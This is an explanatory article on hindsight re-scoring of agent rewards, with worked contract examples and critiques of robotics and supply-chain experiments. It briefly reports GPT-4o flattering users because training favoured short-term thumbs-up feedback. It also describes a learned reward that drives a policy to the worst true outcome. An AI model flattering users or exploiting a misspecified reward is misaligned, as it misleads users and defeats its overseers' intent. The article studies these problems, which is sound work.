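# Hindsight Re-scoring of Agent Rewards

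## What problem does hindsight re-scoring address?

Hindsight re-scoring is a way of training AI agents in which an evaluator judges an action twice, first on what is visible right after it and again once later events have shown its consequences. The agent is then trained on the second judgement. An action that looked good at first but later did harm gets a bad score, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. The term is a description, not an established name. Papers use the terms retrospective reflection, retrospective scores, hindsight feedback and hindsight credit.

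In this form, the idea comes from robotics. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had robots that run on language models reassess their earlier decisions. For example, an object in an easily reached compartment may seem well placed until it turns out to block the only space for a larger one. In *From Topology to Trajectory*, Luo (2026) applied the method to a simulated semiconductor supply chain and described it as penalising short-term gains that lead to long-term systemic risk, the risk that many actions together cause a whole network to fail.

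### How scores train an agent

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind all this, an agent is a program that acts in some environment, observes what follows and acts again. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually a trained neural network. The reward is a number that rates an action or its result. Training aims to make the return as large as possible, that is, the sum of the rewards from a given step on, and it usually shrinks the later ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

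G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent is completely myopic. The discount factor can also be read as a survival rate, where the interaction has probability 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

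The evaluator that scores an agent's actions may be a program that reads a scoreboard, a person, or a second model. Policy gradient methods use these scores to train the agent, raising the probability of well-scored actions and lowering that of badly scored ones. REINFORCE is the oldest of these methods. As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each update is the product of a step size, the return minus a baseline (often the average score), and the direction of parameter change that would make the action more probable. The rule has no separate term for harm, so the agent can learn about harm only through the score, and a wrong score trains it just as effectively as a right one.

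Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model rates them, and the training algorithm uses the ratings to adjust the language model. As Lambert explains, one answer usually makes up a whole episode. The whole answer receives a single reward, developers usually leave out discounting (γ = 1), and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. Because the episode ends with the answer, the reward doesn't include later consequences, such as what a user does with the advice next month, even when γ = 1.

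In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its training signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who enjoys a compliment can give it a thumbs-up immediately, but may not record any regret they feel later. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

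Raters look ahead to some extent, so an immediate score may already include a guess about the future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like them better, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A reward function learned from such choices can assign reward to the means as if it were the end. In the paper's smallest example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state (reward −1) to reach a large prize M, then wait a long time for another try. If the learned reward for the unpleasant state is even M/20, the best-scoring policy is to stay there forever, which yields the lowest possible average of the actual reward. It is therefore useful to distinguish scores from rewards, since an immediate score is partly a forecast and leaves out any harm the rater does not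 foresee.

### A cheap contract and a secure one

Suppose a company lets an agent choose its supplier. A cheap contract brings a reward of 8 at once, and with a probability of 50% a shortage costing 20 follows three steps later. A secure contract brings only 5 but carries a 10% chance of the same shortage. (Luo mentions a case of this sort, a cheap contract that looks like a success until tariffs arrive months later. The numbers here are purely illustrative.)

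The expected return of the cheap contract is 8 − 0.5 × 20 × γ³, or 8 − 10γ³. For the secure contract it is 5 − 2γ³.

| Discount factor γ | Cheap contract | Secure contract | Better choice by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | −2 | 3 | secure |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 3.54 | secure |
| about 0.72 | 4.25 | 4.25 | neither |
| 0.5 | 6.75 | 4.75 | cheap |
| 0 | 8 | 5 | cheap |

The two values are equal when γ³ = 0.375. Below that point, an agent that maximises its return signs the cheap contract, even though the company loses an average of 2 on it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. If γ is the probability of surviving each step, a firm with γ = 0.5 has an even chance of closing at every step and may well be right to take the money. For a firm that intends to stay in business, the low γ is the wrong setting.

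The length of the delay matters as much as γ. If each step is a day and the shortage takes ninety days to arrive, γ has to exceed 0.989 for the secure contract to have the higher discounted return. At γ = 0.95, which seems high, a loss of 20 ninety days away counts for about 0.2.

Suppose a policy picks each contract half the time, and training uses the average score as the baseline. If the evaluator scores only what it sees on the day, the cheap contract gets 8 and the other gets 5. The average is 6.5, so the cheap contract is 1.5 above the baseline and becomes more probable. With the full undiscounted values, the cheap contract gets −2 and the other gets 3. The average is then 0.5, so the cheap contract is 2.5 below the baseline and the same update rule makes it less probable. Hindsight re-scoring tries to produce this change of sign by replacing the immediate score with a retrospective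 one.

These are averages, and a single season can turn out quite differently. Without a shortage, the cheap contract ends at 8, more than the secure one can ever earn. The worst result, −15, occurs when a secure contract fails anyway. An evaluator that looks back on one season has access to that season's outcome but not to the odds behind it.

### Late, missing and misattributed harm

A test of current language models closely parallels the contract example. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which a model runs the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a buying rule that never adapts to changed conditions, and all 16 trailed a scripted expert by more than $3,000 a quarter. Several problems in the simulated business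 look alike to the buyer but need different fixes.

Late harm enters the reward after a delay. A shortage at the company's own plant is a clear example. In SMB Bench, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered cuts its later orders, and three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce the volume by two-thirds. Because the information does arrive, trainers can wait for it or predict it. They can raise γ, teach the agent to predict the losses still to come (as temporal-difference learning does), or re-score the action once the loss is in. Re-scoring works only if the window, the stretch of later events that the evaluator sees, is long enough. With a window of two steps, the cheap contract keeps its score of 8. Bansal and colleagues faced a version of this problem on day 90, when some of the damage from earlier short deliveries had yet to occur. Their grader deducts a reserve for 28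 days of reduced customer orders, which also stops a buyer from scoring well by neglecting customers near the end.

If the shortage falls on a hospital further down the chain and nobody reports it back, the harm never enters the reward. The cheap contract is then worth 8 and the secure one 5 at every value of γ, so a perfectly patient agent makes the same choice as a myopic one. A longer window doesn't help either, because an evaluator that rereads a log without the shortage has no reason to change the 8. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis of civilisational risk, treats the general problem as one of specification, in which reward functions and performance measures "may omit consequences that become important once the system acts". The fix has to come from outside the learning algorithm. Someone must either measure the harm and add it to the reward, or make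 the company liable for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that liability works only if the harm can be traced to an actor.

Re-scoring does help in an intermediate case, where the log shows an event that the reward formula leaves out. A formula that adds up the company's receipts will not count a line about the hospital running out of stock, but a person or language model reading that line can lower the contract's score. In SMB Bench, even the log has gaps. Shoppers who find an empty shelf leave no record, so the sales figures understate demand. The fixed buying rule uses sales figures corrected for this, which fixes a measurement problem and does not depend on waiting longer to score.

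Misattributed harm enters the reward but is assigned to the wrong action. Suppose the agent places a routine freight order on the day the shortage appears, and the evaluator assigns the 20 to that order. The contract keeps its good score, so training makes cheap contracts more likely and sensible freight orders less likely. Credit assignment, a problem Marvin Minsky raised in 1961, is the task of working out how much each earlier action contributed to an outcome. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that most methods rely on recency, and so reinforce actions close to an outcome even when a remote one was responsible. Spreading the blame evenly doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang observes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) that, in long agent runs, this gives a single wrong tool call at turn 3 the same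 penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

An agent can also blame a poor result on something other than its own actions. In one SMB Bench run, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not switch on protection against short deliveries until day 71. It had received the figures in time, but it did not know what would have happened had it acted differently. Neither a higher γ nor a longer window supplies that counterfactual.

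A log may not show what would have happened under the other choice. Zhang proves that text, action and outcome alone can be insufficient to determine even the sign of an action's credit. In the contract example, suppose a buyer follows a private tip, takes the cheap contract in half of all seasons and the secure one in the other half, and never suffers a shortage. The log would be the same whether the cheap contract would have failed in the seasons when the buyer avoided it or the secure one would have failed in the others. Yet the cheap contract is the riskier choice in the first case and the safer one in the second. Restoring the situation before the choice and running both branches would settle the question. SMB Bench allows this because its designers can replay a quarter from any morning. They took 50 episodes in which a model had noted that it should restock and replayed them with the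 noted orders placed, which raised the quarter's net value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

Models often diagnosed the problem correctly in those notes but did not change what they did. Across 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries, models linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in writing in 21.4% of cases. They also extended protection to all customers within three days of the note in only 3.7%. This gap is a reason to train on a revised judgement rather than only leave it in the agent's notes. Bansal and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from recorded mornings, not by re-scoring. In a business it had not seen before, the trained model withdrew customer protection once a quarter on average, down from 5.8 times, and the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard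 error of $1,133, too uncertain to count as established. The model still stocked too little early in the quarter, so protecting customers more steadily meant covering its promises with expensive emergency purchases.

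## How is a past action re-scored?

Hong and colleagues describe in detail how to train a robot on a revised judgement. They update its weights in the middle of a task, rather than in a separate training phase, using a language model's scores for the robot's recent actions.

The system uses three language models. The policy proposes actions. A forecaster, which Hong and colleagues call the internal reflection model, scores each proposed action before the robot acts. An evaluator, which they call the external reflection model, scores the action afterwards. All three start as copies of one model, which the researchers fine-tuned on example tasks that GPT-5 wrote and a physics simulator checked. The policy and the forecaster keep learning during a task, while the evaluator stays frozen so that its scoring standard doesn't change.

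### The loop, step by step

1. The policy receives the task, the current observation, the previous action and the evaluator's comment on that action. It proposes several candidates, at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more varied).
2. The forecaster writes a comment on each candidate and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
3. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest score, and the simulator reports whether the action physically worked.
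4. The evaluator compares the scene before and after, writes a comment and gives the immediate score. All of this goes into a working memory.
5. Once the working memory holds K steps, or the robot reaches a milestone, the evaluator re-scores the stored actions with the later events in view.
6. The policy and the forecaster train on the results, and the working memory is cleared.

In the household tasks K was 5, the robot had 30 steps to finish, and leaving a room counted as a milestone.

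To re-score an action, the evaluator receives the action, its own latest comment and score for it, everything in the working memory and the current observation. It therefore revises its earlier comment and score. A second buffer stores the latest retrospective comment and score for every earlier action, and the evaluator re-scores those actions in each later round.

One type of household task depends on this second buffer. A robot has to fetch a vegetable for a meal, with tomatoes in one room and lettuce, which the household prefers, in another. If the robot takes a tomato and leaves the room, the evaluator has no reason to lower that choice's score in the first re-scoring. It can do so only in a later round, after the robot has found the lettuce. By then the working memory may no longer hold the steps around the original choice, so the evaluator depends heavily on its last comment. This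 case also falls outside the examples that Hong and colleagues used to teach it retrospective scoring, which covered actions from the room the robot had just left.

Re-scoring every earlier action in each round takes more computation as the task goes on. With a round every five steps and no extra milestones, a 30-step task needs 5 + 10 + … + 30 = 105 retrospective judgements, compared with 30 if the evaluator revisits each action once. Hong and colleagues allow sampling from the older actions when there are too many.

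### From a score to an update

A retrospective score s becomes a reward r between −1 and 1:

r = 2s/100 − 1

A score of 0 gives −1, 50 gives 0 and 100 gives 1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is then

loss = −r × log p(action)

where p(action) is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole action, worded as it was. This is REINFORCE with a score in place of the return, so a positive r makes the action more probable and a negative r makes it less probable. There is no γ and no sum of later rewards, so any weighing of a distant loss against a quick gain has to happen inside the evaluator's choice of a number.

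Suppose the evaluator gives the cheap contract 85 (r = 0.7) on the day of signing and 30 (r = −0.4) once the shortage has struck. Suppose also that the policy is very simple, with one adjustable number setting the probability of choosing each contract, currently 50%. One update with a step size of 1 would raise the cheap contract's probability to about 59% under the immediate score, but lower it to about 45% under the retrospective score.

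Only retrospective scores enter the policy update, so the 85 does damage only if re-scoring leaves it in place. This can happen if the round comes too early. Suppose the company signs the contract at step 3 and the shortage arrives at step 6. At step 5 the evaluator has seen nothing go wrong and may well leave the score at 85, so the policy trains on +0.7. At step 10 the evaluator can see the shortage, and the policy trains on −0.4. If both rounds have the same effect per unit of reward, the total for signing is still +0.3 after the correction, and it takes another round at −0.4 to bring it below zero.

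The schedule also gives early actions more influence. Training rounds occur every fifth step, so an action from the first five steps is used in six rounds and an action from the last five is used in one. If the robot completes the task, the published loop stops before the evaluator has scored the final action, so the policy never trains on the success.

### Teaching the forecaster

The forecaster learns to predict the comment that the evaluator writes in hindsight. Its input contains only what was available before the action, while the comment draws on what happened later. The forecaster has its own loss, the negative log-probability of the evaluator's comment. As printed, this loss has no separate term for the score, so unless the comment's text includes the score, training can improve the forecaster's scores only by improving its comments.

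This second update can matter more than the first. Suppose the policy draws three candidates independently, and each is equally likely to be the cheap contract or the secure one. If the forecaster ranks the cheap contract higher, the agent signs it whenever at least one candidate is cheap, which happens 87.5% of the time. Lowering the policy's probability of drawing the cheap contract from 50% to 45% reduces that only to 83%. If the forecaster comes to rank the secure contract higher, the agent signs the cheap one only when all three candidates are cheap, which happens 12.5% of the time even if the policy hasn't changed.

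Each round supplies only a few examples, and a model trained heavily on a few examples can lose what it learned earlier. Hong and colleagues guard against this with regularisation pairs. They sample actions that the robot has not tried, record the forecaster's current comment and score for each, and add these pairs to the training set until they make up half of it. Because their targets match what the forecaster already produces, the pairs change it very little at first, but they counteract the hindsight examples if those shift its outputs too far.

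The published algorithm updates the policy on the same mixed set of tried and untried actions. If the forecaster rates an untried action at 80, the action gets r = 0.6 and the update makes it more probable, although the robot has never carried it out. On this reading of the algorithm, half of the policy's training examples are based on forecasts.

### How ReflectiChain differs

Luo's ReflectiChain, the system for semiconductor supply chains, uses the same conversion and loss. It adds a world model, a learned simulator that predicts each candidate's reward, but the rest of its loop is shorter.

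| Stage | Hong and colleagues | ReflectiChain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | Highest forecaster score | Highest weighted sum of forecaster score and world-model prediction |
| Immediate judgement | Comment and score | Comment |
| Trigger for re-scoring | K steps or a milestone | K steps or the end of the task |
| Actions re-scored | Current window and earlier actions | Current window |
| Models trained | Policy and forecaster | Policy |
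| Regularisation pairs | Yes | No |
| After training | Clears working memory, keeps retrospective verdicts | Clears the buffer |
| At the end of the task | Stops before re-scoring the last steps | Re-scores the last steps |

ReflectiChain's algorithm doesn't train the forecaster, so hindsight can change which candidates the policy proposes but not how the forecaster ranks them. The world model may compensate. In one trace that Luo gives, the forecaster scored all three candidates at 85, but the world model predicted a negative reward for one of them, which counted against it. The algorithm doesn't update the world model either, so a harm that neither model predicts will still be missing from later rankings.

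Clearing the buffer matters most for late harm. ReflectiChain re-scores an action once, at the end of the window in which it falls. With K = 3, the first action has two later steps behind it when the evaluator looks back, the second has one and the third has none. For that third action, the retrospective score rests on almost the same evidence as the immediate comment. (Luo describes the re-scoring as tracing risks over the subsequent three steps, which is one more than the algorithm allows even the first action.)

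A shortage three steps after signing can't affect the contract's score when K = 3. It can when K = 5 if the company signs at the first or second step of a window, and when K = 10 if it signs at any of the first seven. So whether the agent learns from the shortage depends partly on when in the window the company signs. In Hong and colleagues' version, a contract signed late in one window is scored again in the next, after the shortage has appeared. An old action may also keep influencing ReflectiChain, because the algorithm never empties its separate list of losses, but only through the one score it received.

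### Choosing the window

Luo reports that K = 3 gave the most reliable training. At K = 1 the updates missed delayed effects and the policy oscillated. At K = 10 the link between an early action and the final outcome became too weak, and learning stalled. Luo gives no figures for these three settings. Even if the ranking is right for this simulation, three steps can't be a general recommendation, because some harms take longer to appear than others. A longer window also includes more events unrelated to the action, which the evaluator has to separate from the action's effects.

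Re-scoring at milestones follows the structure of the task. When a robot leaves a room, it has usually finished a piece of work, so an evaluator can judge the actions in that room together. For a supply contract, the natural milestone would be the last delivery, however many steps that takes. But the agent helps to decide when it reaches a milestone. If a robot leaves a room early, the evaluator has less evidence to judge it on, at least in the first round. Frequent rounds also take more computation. Hong and colleagues needed about four times as much when they trained on the immediate score after every step.

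*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the widest window, which runs from a given moment to the end of the episode. A language model reads all the states, actions and rewards in that window and writes advice for the moment where it starts. The advice is added to the agent's prompt, and the method estimates how good each action was from the change in the agent's choices. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off at K steps, but feedback arrives only after the episode ends, which is too late for a robot that has to recover from a mistake halfway through a task.

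*CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training agents that search for information, gives its evaluator the correct answer as well as the whole run. The evaluator, again a frozen language model, labels each search as good or bad. Knowing the answer makes it easier to tell which searches led towards it, but a company choosing a supplier has no known correct answer to give the evaluator.

### An opinion with a fixed cut-off

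The retrospective score is an evaluator's opinion and may not match the return. In Hong and colleagues' system, the scores' meanings come from guidelines for GPT-5's example tasks. Scores up to 20 are for actions that fail or lead straight to a dead end, 21 to 40 for poor choices that work physically but cause problems later, and 41 to 60 for acceptable but suboptimal choices. Training makes an action scored 55 more probable, even though it is suboptimal under the guidelines.

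Under these guidelines, 30 is a sensible score for a cheap contract that ends in a shortage, but a shortage follows only half the time. If the evaluator leaves the score at 85 in the other half, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.15, even though the contract loses the company an average of 2. To make the average reward negative, the evaluator would have to score the bad seasons below 15, in the band meant for outright failures. The lowest possible score is also 0, which gives r = −1, so a shortage costing 2,000 can receive the same reward as one costing 20. Re-scoring can therefore change the sign of a single update, as in the example above, without making the average update follow the average return.

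The damage from a positive average depends on the alternatives. The loss has no baseline, so each score is compared only with the fixed mark of 50. A contract that scores 60 gains probability even if the other contract would have scored 90.

The missing baseline does no harm on average when a policy trains on actions it has just sampled. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged in this case. Probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the probability of one contract lowers the probability of the other, and over many samples only the difference between their average rewards matters.

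Neither system is in that position, because in both, another model picks the action from several candidates. The actions in the buffer are therefore not a fair sample of what the policy would do. If the forecaster rates the cheap contract higher, the agent signs it nearly every time, at an average reward of 0.15, and hardly ever tries the secure one. The policy then learns to propose the cheap contract even more often. Subtracting the running average would remove most of that effect. Hong and colleagues also make three passes over each training set, and after the first update the policy differs from the one that proposed those actions.

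Under these conditions, a generous evaluator draws the agent towards repeating whatever it has already done, good or bad. Le Roux and colleagues show that, on data from another policy, lowering the baseline pulls the current policy towards the behaviour that produced the data. Adding 20 points to every score raises every r by 0.4, which is the same as lowering the baseline by 0.4. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a related result for a broad class of such updates. In general, the update will change even the best policy unless it reweights the old data to match the current policy, or combines a suitable baseline with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The loss that Hong and colleagues and Luo print includes neither the reweighting nor this combination.

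Negative rewards are risky because −r × log p(action) falls without limit as p(action) approaches zero, so training can keep pushing against an action that the policy already almost never selects. Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics with rewards of 1 and −1 and without safeguards against this. The model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were unusable. Hong and colleagues limit the risk by capping the size of each update and training only a small set of added weights.

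The same property makes a falling loss hard to interpret. Luo reports that an update driven by a retrospective score of 75 reduced the loss from −1.60 to −2.74. A score of 75 gives r = 0.5, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the loss for that action can't be negative. The negative totals must either include actions that scored under 50 or come from a different formula. If they include such actions, the loss could have fallen simply because the policy became less likely to choose them, even if it hadn't found better ones.

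## What have experiments with self-scoring agents shown?

A loss can fall without the policy improving, so the useful evidence is how often the agents complete their tasks. Hong and colleagues tested their robots on four kinds of simulated household tasks. In fitting tasks, the robot packs objects into tight spaces. In selection tasks, it finds the best item for a purpose, and in preparation tasks, it must carry out steps in the right order. Hybrid tasks combine these demands. GPT-5 wrote the tasks, and no evaluation task shared a scene or an arrangement of objects with the training examples. A run counted as a success only if the robot met every requirement within 30 steps.

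The full method succeeded 33.7% of the time. The best of the six rival methods in the main comparison, Self-Refine, succeeded 11.2% of the time. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own proposal before acting. The researchers also switched off parts of their system to see which ones mattered.

| Success rate (%) | Fitting | Selection | Preparation | Hybrid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
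| Full method | 44.7 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 25.8 | 33.7 |
| Only the forecaster learns | 25.5 | 26.5 | 20.6 | 16.1 | 22.2 |
| Only the policy learns | 12.8 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| No learning, forecaster still picks the action | 6.4 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| Learning, but no choice between candidates | 33.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Self-Refine | 10.6 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 11.2 |

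The averages give the four kinds of task equal weight. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a test set of 175 tasks, of which the full method solved 60 and Self-Refine 20. The exception is 33.5%, which does not correspond to a whole number of the 47 fitting tasks. The gap between the two methods is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks.

Variation between runs is harder to judge. The robot samples its actions at random and retrains on the results, but Hong and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The only hint is that the version with neither part scores 10.4% in one comparison and 8.8% in another. The difference comes entirely from the hybrid tasks, of which it solved four in one comparison and two in the other. The two scores could come from separate runs, or one could be a copying mistake.

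Most of the benefit seems to come from training the forecaster. Training only the policy left the robot's success rate at about 12%, the same as with no learning. Training only the forecaster raised it to 22.2%, and training both raised it to 33.7%. This fits the worked example of the two contracts, where the forecaster's ranking mattered most. These results therefore lend little support to a system like ReflectiChain, whose forecaster never learns.

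### Hindsight or just practice?

Switching off learning removes everything the robot gains from experience, so the table can't show whether hindsight itself matters. The most direct test of hindsight is a version of the robot that trained on the immediate score after every step. It used more computation but succeeded only 15.6% of the time. Learning from immediate scores raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points over no learning, compared with about 21 for learning from retrospective scores.

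This is good evidence for re-scoring on these tasks, but the two versions differ in their schedule as well as their scores. One updates after every step, while the other usually waits for five. Frequent updates on very few examples could do damage regardless of how the examples are scored. A cleaner test would keep the five-step schedule and change only the scores.

Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. The full method takes about three times as long per step as the version with neither part, so Hong and colleagues gave that version three times as many steps. Its success rate fell from 8.8% to 8.5%. A tree search that used the forecaster to compare possible sequences of actions reached 15.4%, but it took five to eight times as much computation as the full method.

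The strongest rivals to Hong and colleagues' model in the main comparison were two commercial models from 2025. With no training on the tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 20.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%. Hong and colleagues conclude that their model did better because of learning during the task rather than model size. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because their model had also trained on examples of the same four kinds of task. Both commercial models are now more than a year old, and neither had a chance to use the reflection loop.

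That initial training was essential. Without it, the full loop solved no tasks, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate only to 2.1%. The untrained models often failed to write their actions and scores in the required format.

The tasks also suit the method. Hong and colleagues built them around early choices that cause trouble later, because the benchmark they started from has few such cases. That is a sensible way to test a mechanism for handling delayed harm, but the gain is a poor guide to how much the method would help with ordinary chores, where an early mistake may matter less.

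### Cupboards and a real arm

In a second benchmark, a simulated robot arm puts 6 to 10 objects into a cupboard with 6 to 8 compartments. Only one arrangement fits everything, so putting a small object in a large compartment can make the task fail several moves later. The full method fitted 60.2% of objects into a compartment, compared with 45.2% without learning and 53.5% without a choice between candidates.

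However, only 25.3% of objects were in the correct compartment, so more than half of those that fitted were in the wrong place. The 60.2% figure counts the kind of early success that re-scoring is supposed to mark down.

Hong and colleagues also compared their robot with one that planned five to ten actions ahead, carried out the first and planned again. The planning robot fitted 57.8% of objects and placed 25.8% correctly, using five times as much computation. They argue that explicit planning is unnecessary because hindsight trains the forecaster to anticipate later problems. The two robots' results are close enough to support leaving out planning to save computation, but they don't show that planning makes the robot worse.

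The robot did worse with a larger adapter, the small set of added weights that it trains during a task. With the best settings, the robot fitted 60.0% of objects in this series of tests. Doubling the adapter's size at the same relative strength reduced that to 41.5%, and a still larger adapter reduced it to 34.8%, well below the robot that never learned. According to Hong and colleagues, each round of training had only 10 to 15 re-scored examples, and the larger adapters ended up proposing the same action whatever the scene. Size alone was not the problem, since the doubled adapter reached 57.8% when its updates had half the strength.

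Using a bigger model didn't consistently help either. The method fitted 48.5% of objects with a 2-billion-parameter model, 60.2% with a 3-billion one and 52.7% with a 7-billion one. Hong and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to adapt during a task, but this is only a guess, because there is just one figure for each size.

The researchers also ran the cupboard task on a real Franka Panda arm, with an overhead camera and a signal for whether each object had stayed inside its target compartment. In their examples, the robot recovers from failed placements and lowers its score for an earlier decision. They don't report the number of trials or a success rate, so the examples show that the loop can run on hardware but not how reliably.

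### Were the revised scores right?

Hong and colleagues checked whether each revision moved the score in the right direction, given the actual outcome. It did so 99% of the time in the household scenes and 95% of the time in HM3D, a set of 3D scans of real buildings that the models had not trained on.

Checking only whether a score moves in the right direction is a lenient test. If placing an object blocks the only space for a larger one, lowering the placement's score from 85 to 60 counts as a correct revision, but training still favours the placement because 60 is above the cut-off of 50. A stricter test would measure how often harmful actions end up with scores below 50.

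Human annotators also rated the retrospective comments. In the household scenes, they judged 98% of the comments factually correct, 95% causally sound and 99% useful, and the figures for HM3D were similar. All six ratings are identical to those for the evaluator's immediate comments, so they don't show that hindsight improved the comments.

In another test, people wrote the reflections in place of the evaluator. On 41 HM3D tasks, the agent succeeded nine times (21.9%) with human reflections and eight times (19.5%) with the model's. On a new type of cleaning task, the success rate was 40.0% with either source. On a rearranging task, it was 33.3% with human reflections and 26.7% with the model's. Hong and colleagues interpret these results as nearly identical performance. The samples are too small to rule out a real advantage for human reflections, but they make a very large one unlikely.

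The evaluator's job was made easier by the simulator, which reported whether each action had physically worked. The later problem, such as having nowhere to put an object, was also often visible in the scene. In a supply chain, the link between a contract and a shortage is much less visible.

### ReflectiChain's simulated supply chain

Luo tested ReflectiChain in Semi-Sim, a simulated semiconductor industry in which six nodes represent companies such as TSMC and ASML, and seven links connect them. A language model generates shocks such as export bans, and each run lasts 30 steps. Luo compared ReflectiChain with two ordinary language models and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

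| Measure | PPO | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B | ReflectiChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cash | 0 | 410,125 | 547,650 | 894,320 |
| Compliance score | 0 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Operability ratio | 0% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 88.5% |
| Average risk level (lower is better) | 100 | 73.27 | 68.45 | 35.20 |

The two language models complied perfectly, but largely by halting operations, which Luo calls decision paralysis. PPO kept choosing invalid actions and scored zero for cash, compliance and operability. ReflectiChain beat all three, but the two language models had no training in the simulation, and none of the three was a strong baseline, such as a language model trained on the simulator's ordinary rewards. Luo reports no repeated runs or error bars, and the list of metric definitions omits the operability ratio, on which the improvement looks largest.

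The paper's headline result is a 250% improvement in average step reward over the strongest language-model baselines, but it gives no step rewards for those baselines. The figure does match the improvement from 0.052 for the system without its world model to 0.184 for the full system.

Removing retrospective learning reduced the step reward from 0.184 to 0.112, a loss of 39%. This was the smallest loss in the three tests where Luo removed a component. Removing the forecaster reduced the reward to −0.045. This seems inconsistent with the paper's finding that the forecaster's scores clustered between 92 and 95 and had little influence on which action the system chose.

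The 39% also can't be attributed to hindsight, because removing retrospective learning stops the policy from learning at all, and Luo has no version that trains on immediate scores. The household results were informative because they included that comparison.

### Did it penalise delayed harm?

Luo writes that retrospective evaluation works by "penalizing actions that yield short-term gains but trigger long-term systemic risks". The evidence is a plot of each action's execution reward (the reward given when it is carried out) against its retrospective score. The two mostly rise together, and Luo interprets the outliers as corrections for delayed effects.

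An action with a high reward and a low retrospective score may have caused harm later, but the evaluator may also have marked it down for an unrelated reason or scored inconsistently. All three cases would look the same on the plot. Telling them apart would require checking whether risk rose more after the penalised actions than after similar actions that kept their high scores. Semi-Sim could supply the data, because it calculates the risk at every node at every step. A better test would be to rerun the simulator from the same point with a different action.

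"Long-term" is also a generous term for a window that shows the evaluator at most two later steps, in a simulation that lasts 30.

The ablation doesn't show whether re-scoring lowered risk, because Luo gives the average risk level for the full system but not for the version without retrospective learning. It does report average retrospective scores, which fell from 85 to 70 when that learning was removed. But the system trains on those scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the training worked. An agent that learns what its evaluator scores highly will raise them whether or not it does less harm.

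For now, the claim is a plausible description of what the evaluator is meant to do. The experiment doesn't show that it did so.

### Later tests

*ReflectiChain* (Luo, 2026), a follow-up from June 2026, fixes some of these problems. It uses a larger network of ten nodes and about 30 links, and reports the spread across five random seeds. It also penalises the policy for drifting too far from the original model, which the earlier loss did not do. Without this penalty, variance rose by 81%.

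The follow-up measured the effect of window length. Performance was 22.3% lower with a one-step window and 5.2% lower with a seven-step window than with a three-step window. Removing retrospective learning cut compliance by 12.8 percentage points. This is firmer evidence that the learning helps, but complying with stated rules is different from avoiding harm that appears later.

ReflectiChain's largest gain was in rationale consistency, which a language-inference model computes from the agent's stated reasoning. It scored 88.5%, compared with 66.5% for ReflAct, a method that prompts the model to reflect on its goal. Its advantage in behaviour was much smaller: on what appears to be the same compliance measure, ReflectiChain reached 84.3% and a tree search 82.1%, with standard deviations of about 2.5 points each.

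ReflectiChain scored 1.85 on another measure, which the paper calls TS without spelling it out. This was the lowest score of any language-model strategy, as the others ranged from 2.11 to 9.15. Luo says this is by design, because the system puts compliance ahead of profit. The comparison still includes no rival language model that updates its weights. Luo also lists "circular evaluation" as a limitation, since the evaluator belongs to the same model family as the adversary that creates some of the shocks. Fixed rules catch physically impossible actions, but a language model still makes the softer judgements.

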